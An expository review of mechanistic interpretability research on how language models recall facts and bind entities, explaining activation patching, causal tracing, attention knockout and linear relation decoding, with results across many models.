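# Entity binding and factual recall in language models as test cases for mechanistic interpretability

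## The two tasks and how interventions test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine a trained model's parameters and the numbers it produces at each step, and try to work out which steps matter for a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Most of the models studied are large language models, which read a text and predict how it continues. These models do too many things to study all at once, so researchers pick narrow tasks, often factual recall or entity binding.

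In factual recall, a model completes a statement from knowledge it acquired in training. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write each fact as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (located in) and object (Seattle).

In entity binding, the prompt supplies the facts, and the model has to represent which fact belongs to which entity. The standard example comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The prompt contains the sentences "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by the question "Which city does Bob live in?" The correct answer is Bangkok. Alice and Bob are the entities, and France and Thailand are their attributes.

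### Weights and activations

A model's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are numbers it computes from each prompt. The Space Needle prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the link between the Space Needle and Seattle must come from the weights.

Bob's country cannot come from the weights, because the next prompt may put Bob in France, and the model must then answer "Paris" with the same weights. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding has to happen in the activations. Experimenters can rule out recall from the weights by shuffling the pairings. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) drew new pairings of nouns and action words for every trial, so that a noun alone carried no information about its partner.

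The Bob example also needs some recall. The prompt never mentions Bangkok, so the model has to find that Bob goes with Thailand and also supply Thailand's capital from its weights. A wrong answer could come from a failure at either step. Other binding prompts avoid this complication by including the answer in the text. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a prompt puts the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, and the model has to complete "Box D contains the".

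### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, layer l does the following:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, and the other two terms are what the layer's attention heads and its MLP add to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the components so far have added. It therefore makes sense to talk about one component's contribution to an answer.

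An attention head copies information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to take from that token and each earlier one, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's current vector. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

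Only attention moves information between positions, and it only moves it forwards. The vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is in the city of", and any information about the Space Needle that reaches the final "of" must travel through attention heads. In the Bob prompt, the model computes the vectors for both statements without access to the question, so it must answer using vectors that it built before it was clear which person mattered.

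After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris".

### Why decoding a fact does not show its use

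One way to look for a fact inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts, say, Bob's country. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but not that any later layer uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe succeeds on a vector designed to have no influence on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes only as a way to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

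Real models show this gap too, giving wrong answers while holding some usable information about the right pairing. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave 16 language models lists of eight pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. They then looked only at the trials that a model got wrong, and 14 models made enough mistakes to measure. On those models' wrong trials, a probe on the residual stream at the final token recovered the correct partner about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking at random from the eight words on the list. When they kept the list and changed only the question, the probe's output generally changed to match, so it was not just picking up words from the list.

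They also pushed the activation towards the answer the probe had decoded, which raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. Pushing towards the known correct answer instead fixed every error in some models but only 18% of errors in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. An activation from which a probe can read the answer may therefore have little effect on the model's output.

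### Patching an activation

Researchers test whether a model uses an activation by changing the activation and seeing what happens. The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. Suppose a drug treats a disease but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

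Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one example, a model reading "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set chosen neurons to the values they take for "man", and measured how much the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities changed. In a related test on attention, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Vig and colleagues point out that such comparisons are possible because a network can be run twice on the same sentence, whereas the same patient can't be observed both with and without a drug.

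The general technique is activation patching: replacing an internal activation in one run with a value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value.
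3. Check how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark and keeps the language, sentence structure and type of question the same. Patching between "city of" and "country of" prompts would instead locate the components that select which attribute to recall. Patching will not detect a component that does the same thing in both prompts, even if the model depends on it heavily. Setting an activation to zero is less precise because it removes everything the activation carries, not just the information about the landmark.

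An interchange intervention is a patch in which the inserted value comes from a run on a different, valid prompt. Geiger and colleagues use it to test precise hypotheses. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location in the network holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5, 6, save the activation at that location, and insert it into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network ignored the location, the output would stay at 6. One match could be luck, so the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs.

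Feng and Steinhardt apply the same reasoning to Alice and Bob. They replace the activations at a token such as "France" with those from a prompt about other people and countries, keep the context's other activations at their original values, and ask about each person. If no answer changed, the replaced activations would play no part in the task. If every answer matched the other prompt, the activations would contain the information from the whole context. Neither extreme is likely, and which answers change shows what information the activations at that token contain.

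### Total and indirect effect

Meng and colleagues measure the importance of an activation with three runs. The clean run uses the normal prompt. The corrupted run damages the information about the subject, in their case by adding random noise to its token vectors. The third run is corrupted too, except that the experimenters restore one activation to its clean value. Each run gives a probability for the correct answer, and two differences follow:

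- Total effect = clean probability − corrupted probability
- Indirect effect = patched probability − corrupted probability

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 after restoring a single activation. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so restoring this one activation recovers half of the probability lost to the corruption.

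The effects of different activations can overlap, so that half is not the activation's share of the total effect. Another activation, a few layers later, might restore 0.50 because it passes on the same information. The two effects would then add up to 0.85, more than the total. There is also a direct effect, the influence that bypasses the chosen component. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, and transformers are not linear. Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close in their experiments, and called this surprising.

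The measured effect of a patch also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or logits. If "Seattle" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the probabilities above would correspond to logit differences of about 1.39, −2.20 and −0.20, and the patch would restore 56% of the lost logit difference, compared with 50% of the lost probability. The two measures can disagree much more than this. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream and their contributions add up more naturally in logits. However, a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the logit difference and looks like a recovery.

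### Restoring and corrupting

A patch can go in either direction. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that one result does not imply the other. They show why with two components, A and B, that feed into an output:

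| How the output depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No recovery, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer recovers | No change, because B still works |

An experimenter needs to both restore and corrupt activations, because restoring alone misses A and B when the model needs both, and corrupting alone misses them when either can replace the other. Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A later attention head may depend on an earlier one, and some models have backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

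In the invented Space Needle case, suppose that corrupting the same activation in a clean run lowered the probability of "Seattle" only from 0.80 to 0.75. Restoring the activation recovers half of the loss, but corrupting it has little effect, probably because the model has a second way to produce "Seattle".

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the restored activation relies on the rest of the corrupted run, which still contains an English sentence asking for a city. It relies on earlier components too, since a clean activation at layer 20 already includes the results of the clean layers before it. Restoring it can therefore bring back the answer even if the decisive step happened at layer 5.

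### What makes these tasks good test cases

Patching needs an output that is easy to score, and both tasks have one. The answer is usually a single word, so a program can check it, and its logit can be used to measure partial changes that accuracy would not capture.

Experimenters can also easily change one element of the prompt and keep the rest fixed, whether that element is the landmark, the relation, the order of the people or the person in the question. In factual recall, *Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied the activation at the final token between prompts that differed in either the relation (such as "capital" or "language") or the entity (such as France). Across four models, the copied activation began to carry over the relation 10 to 16 tested layers before it carried over the entity.

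Most useful of all, an experimenter can choose the prompts so that rival explanations predict different words. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for binding. In their original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the counterfactual prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copy the activation at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original one. The answer then depends on what that activation carries:

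| What the activation carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause in question (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

A drop in accuracy alone could not separate these cases, since jam, ale and pie are all wrong answers to the question about Tim. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) likewise calls for researchers testing binding to predict which answer the intervention will change, and to use patches from unrelated prompts as a control for general disruption. Even this design cannot show whether the activation holds a pointer to the answer or the finished answer itself, because "pie" is the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a separate experiment to tell the two apart.

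Experimenters know the right answer and control every element of the prompt, so they can use the tasks to test interpretation methods as well as models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses an entity binding task and a factual recall task to find the inputs on which a proposed explanation of a model fails.

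## Tracing a recalled fact through the network

Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing and used it to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The test consists of a clean run, a run with noise on the subject, and a noisy run with one activation restored. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It is tiny by 2026 standards, and its numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers who do later tracing work either copy the procedure or dispute it.

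### The three runs

In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, enough to hide most of the subject's name. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeated this run ten times for each prompt. In the third run, they restored the clean vector at one token and one layer. They did this for every token and layer to produce a map of indirect effects.

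Meng and colleagues used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

The map has two regions with strong effects. One of them, the late site, is at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. This is expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token's final vector, so restoring that vector always brings back the clean answer.

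The early site is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points on average. That is nearly half of the total effect, even though the rest of the name stayed corrupted and several words remained before the prediction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the first position where the model can have the whole name available.

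Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points, for a window centred on layer 17, while the attention effect peaked at 1.6 points. Attention had a larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted level.

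The 8.7 points therefore come from one vector, and the 6.6 points from ten MLP layers together, about a fifth of the network.

### Severing the MLP layers

The restored vector at layer 15 might already contain the answer, or it might contain a clean version of the name that later layers still have to look up. Meng and colleagues separated these cases with a modified restoration:

1. They ran the corrupted prompt and saved the MLP outputs at the subject token.
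2. They ran it again and restored one clean vector at that token.
3. In all later layers, they held the MLP outputs at that token at their saved, corrupted values.
4. They compared the indirect effect with the one from an ordinary restoration.

With the MLP layers frozen in this way, restoring a vector from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer helped almost as much as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

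This supports the idea that the MLP layers perform a lookup. Early vectors hold the name, which is useful only if later MLP layers can process it, while higher vectors already hold what those layers retrieved. The change came at about layer 18, with 29 layers remaining, so it wasn't just because few MLP layers were left to freeze. Unlike restoration alone, the experiment also shows that the MLP layers are necessary for a restored early vector to have its effect.

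This test does not single out one layer, because it freezes all the later ones together. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to the 28-layer model GPT-J and found a large gap between the results with frozen and normal MLP layers, which shrank after layer 8. The paper concluded that layers 3 to 8 recall facts jointly, after attention in earlier layers has gathered the subject's name at its last token.

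### The localization hypothesis

From the GPT-2 XL results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls a fact:

- in its MLP layers,
- at a range of middle layers,
- while it processes the last token of the subject.

On this account, each of these MLP layers takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds properties of that subject to the residual stream. The additions accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token of the prompt. The account also includes the conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well, which was tested by editing the weights of a single layer.

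The hypothesis describes averages, and individual facts can deviate from it. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive vectors are at "Mitsubishi", and restoring those at "Electric" has little effect. For Windows Media Player, restoring the vectors at the first word is enough to recover the answer, Microsoft. In some prompts where the model has little confidence, no subject token stands out.

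The strongest layer also varies with wording, even for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. The peak for a particular prompt can therefore differ from the layer 15 peak in the average map, though these few examples, chosen to demonstrate a software tool, don't show how common such shifts are.

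### Noise or another subject

The map also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In one of several variants, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether the subject's last token stood out merely because it was the last one with noise. The early site stayed at the subject's last token. But when they reduced the noise to a third of its usual standard deviation, the probability of the right answer barely fell, leaving almost no effect to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly weaker noise than in the original experiments can let the model recover the answer.

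The alternative is to swap in another valid subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL.

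Adding noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16. Swapping the subject instead made the peak much less visible in both probability and logit difference. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than hide the subject. It produces vectors unlike those the model processed in training, which may disrupt its later layers. Their evidence comes from another task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that normally steer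 the copying recovered the full logit difference between the two names when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping a name, but only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise.

The two methods also remove different information, so damage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden misses components that respond to both as political leaders. Noise also hides what the subjects have in common, so some of its taller peak may come from MLP layers that identify what kind of thing the subject is, which is a real part of recall. Zhang and Nanda's comparison cannot separate this effect from damage, and they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. When GPT-J was tested on addition and subtraction problems, the swap gave the sharper peak, by up to four times.

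They recommend swapping whenever suitable pairs exist. For factual recall, the early site still shows up with swapping, but it is weaker and broader than it appeared in the 2022 map.

### Probability, logits and windows of layers

The choice of output measure mainly changes how the effect spreads over the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

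| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Under both kinds of corruption, the last token looks more dominant when effects are measured in probability than in logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last token. The softmax function explains much of this, because it exaggerates large effects when the answer starts out unlikely. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one starts at 1%. Adding 1 to its logit raises its probability by about 1.7 points, while adding 4 raises it by about 34 points, roughly twenty times as much.

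Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to nearly 0%, restoring such a component cannot lower it much further. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference.

The table also shows that swapping the subject flattens the peak across layers compared with adding noise. But swapping makes the last subject token stand out more from the middle tokens, so the evidence for that token's importance doesn't depend on using noise.

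Restoring several layers at once affects how sharp the peak looks. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. As in the original work, they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability. The joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

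If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects, the layers could be computing something together that none of them can compute alone, which would fit the idea that MLP outputs accumulate. Alternatively, restoring the whole window may keep corrupted information from entering between the restored layers. Either way, the effect comes from the whole window, so the height of the peak doesn't measure how much any one layer contributes.

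### Does the same map appear in other models?

The finding that the last subject token is important for factual recall has held up well across models. The layers involved have often been early ones instead of middle ones, and in some models attention plays a larger part than it did in GPT-2 XL.

Meng and colleagues found the early site in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers was more visible in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found both sites in Mamba, a non-transformer model that has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. They saw strong effects at the subject's last token in middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers.

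The main challenge concerns the MLP layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 correctly recalled facts in each of 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the largest effects, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a version of it that DeepSeek had retrained, early attention had strong effects.

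They then severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated, and got a different picture:

| Model | Effect lost when attention is severed | Effect lost when the MLP is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's retrained Qwen, 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the Qwen models depend on their MLP layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route around a blocked layer. So they tried a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. In the two Qwen models, zeroing early attention sharply reduced the share of words related to the subject among the top 50 predictions. But that measure counts any related word, and doesn't show whether the model still gives the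 right answer.

The conflicting results would be compatible if early attention prepared the input for the MLP layers. Restoring attention would then give those layers a clean name to look up, and severing the MLP layers would cancel the benefit. But if attention only assembled names from several tokens, it should matter less for one-token subjects. Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts with such subjects, and early attention still had a strong effect in the Qwen models. Attention must be contributing something else in these cases that tracing has not identified.

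They also couldn't explain why Qwen differs. MLP layer size, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size did not predict which models relied on attention, and Llama and Qwen use the same type of attention. DeepSeek's retrained models mostly resembled the Llama or Qwen model they came from, which suggests that the pattern forms during the original training.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a smaller difference. In their trace of Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest early effect still came from MLP layers at the last subject token, and early attention made a secondary contribution. This agrees with the 2025 study's results for larger Qwen models, where both kinds of layer contributed. The evidence supports an extra role for early attention in Qwen, but gives little reason to think it replaces the MLP layers.

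Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Every token in these models can attend to words on both sides, so the last subject token is no longer the first with access to the whole name. Park and Jo still found the early site at that token, in early-to-middle MLP layers, in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

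The peaks were lower in the diffusion models. This may have been because those models gave their answers lower probability, so Park and Jo compared facts for which the paired models had similar confidence. For facts with a clean probability above 90%, the best restoration recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama-3-8B and 49% in LLaDA. LLaDA stayed below Llama at every level of confidence, which suggests that its recall is more spread out. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, was an exception, with its strongest effect at the first subject token.

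The form of the input can matter more than the architecture. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced recall in SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 with further training on speech and text. With written prompts, SpiritLM's map was nearly identical to that of the original Llama 2. With spoken versions of the prompts, the effects were far weaker and more diffuse, though still detectable around the subject. This difference may mean that SpiritLM recalls facts differently from speech, but it could also result from the use of synthetic recordings or from errors in locating the subject, since the experimenters had to estimate which stretch of sound corresponded to it before adding noise.

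Some newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the MLP layer with many smaller networks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from a single expert. They worked at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site.

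In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, restoring one expert's contribution at layer 44 gave about half of the whole layer's effect. The same patch taken from a different fact gave no benefit, so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the selected expert at layer 19 restored less than the other active expert, but the pair the model used still restored more than other pairs. The smallest unit that tracing could tie to the recalled fact in Mixtral was therefore a combination of experts.

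## The steps from a subject's name to the answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring a clean vector brings an answer back. It doesn't show how the information travels from the subject to the end of the prompt, or what form it takes on the way. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each model. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Recall seems to go through these steps:

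1. Attention heads in the first layers copy the earlier part of the name to the position of "Music", its last token.
2. Early MLP layers at "Music" add many properties of Beats Music to the residual stream. They have no access to the words "is owned by", so they can't select the relevant one.
3. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, "by".
4. Attention heads at "by" read from "Music" and add "Apple" to the vector at "by".

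The evidence that name tokens are copied comes from a different model, Pythia-2.8B. In the 2023 project *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that attention heads in the model's first two layers copy an athlete's first name to the position of the surname. Geva and colleagues provided the evidence for the other steps.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues tested which transfers of information between positions the answer depends on. An attention head scores each token it could read from, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. This intervention, called attention knockout, stops one position from reading another at the chosen layers. Geva and colleagues used it to block the last token from reading either the subject's tokens or the other tokens, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

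Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the subject does, including in prompts with a different word order. *Relation Before Entity* found the same order using patching.

Knockout can underestimate how much the model depends on a token. Information about Beats Music may already have reached "by" in a lower layer, or it may get there through "is" or "owned". Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but a small effect still wouldn't show that the model can answer without the subject.

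### What the subject's vector contains

To see what the last subject token's vector contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into vocabulary scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Little of this comes from the name's original token vectors, whose average gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

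Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position cut the share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This difference between MLP layers and attention may not hold in the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues tested.

A word can be related to the subject without being a correct fact about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure therefore shows that the vector has become specific to a topic, not that it contains the right answers. The conversion to words is also least reliable in early layers, although Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise.

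### Extracting one answer

Geva and colleagues then converted the output of each attention layer at the last token in the same way. At least one attention layer's top word was the model's final answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share for attention layers to 30.2%.

When an attention layer produced the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads don't just copy the most prominent word. Extraction also depends on the enriched vector. Replacing it with the subject's vectors from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half.

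Attention heads may store some of the facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the top ten results when some head's weights were applied to one of the subject's tokens. This calculation uses the original token vectors instead of the enriched ones, so it only approximates what the heads do in a real run. The result is still evidence against the idea that MLP layers hold all the facts and attention only moves them.

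Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) argue in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the model looks up the answer after the subject's name has been moved to the last token. In their account of "The capital of France is", attention heads carry "France" to the last token, and a later MLP layer turns it into "Paris". In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, "France" became noticeable at the last token at layer 9, and "Paris" overtook it at layer 10. They report the same steps in models up to Llama-2 7B.

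The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. One of the heads that carried country names in GPT-2 small also mapped some countries to their capitals by itself, and a vector from which "France" can be decoded may also contain properties of France. Either an MLP or an attention head could select the requested answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes one network in which an MLP does this, and another that has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation.

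### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the heads in Pythia-2.8B are not very selective, and extract other properties of the subject besides the one the relation specifies. They measured how much each component adds directly to the logit of each possible answer, which is possible because the conversion from the residual stream to logits is almost linear. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads from, so they could also separate the part that comes from the subject from the part that comes from the relation.

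For a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of the answer:

- Subject heads take at least ten times as much of their support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They often extract the same properties whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads have the reverse ratio. They raise many countries, and roughly the same ones for every subject.
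- Mixed heads take a substantial part from both.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many countries without favouring the right one.

The right answer is the one that gets support from both the subject and the relation. The following logits are invented:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
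| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Italy does not rank first in any of the four sources, but it ranks first in their sum. If these were the only possible answers, Italy would have a probability of about 75% and Rome about 20%. Removing the relation heads leaves Italy ahead, 6.0 to 5.7. Removing the MLP layers as well puts Rome ahead, 5.7 to 5.0. An experimenter who removed only one source at a time would miss this combined effect.

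The example also shows that the logit difference between two answers of the same type can't reveal how the model selects that type. The MLP layers contribute nothing to Italy minus Spain and the relation heads contribute −0.5, but each contributes 1.0 to Italy minus Rome. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit studies on this point.

They also tested the relation heads causally by replacing the strongest heads' activations with values from other prompts. Performance didn't fall on average, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that they depend more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was small and handwritten, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support by constructing a one-layer model without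 MLPs that combines a subject head and a relation head to recall facts.

The account may also help explain why models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens the enrichment of A and the extraction of B, but neither helps the model recall A when given B. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect.

### A linear formula for a relation

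Several layers and many heads take part in extraction, but their combined effect can be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it for one relation at a time:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Within a relation, the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

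Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from the model's own computation, without training:

1. They chose eight facts with the same relation. For each one, they built a prompt with the other seven as examples.
2. They computed the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
3. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W.
4. They computed o − Js for each fact and averaged the results to get b.

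The resulting W underestimated how far the output moves, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 in GPT-J.

They tested the formula on new subjects by checking whether its top word matched the full model's. The words matched for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. The method worked poorly when applied to the subject's original token vector, which is further evidence that the early layers add something essential.

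The formula failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies. For company CEOs, it matched GPT-J's answers less than 6% of the time, although the model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode them linearly.

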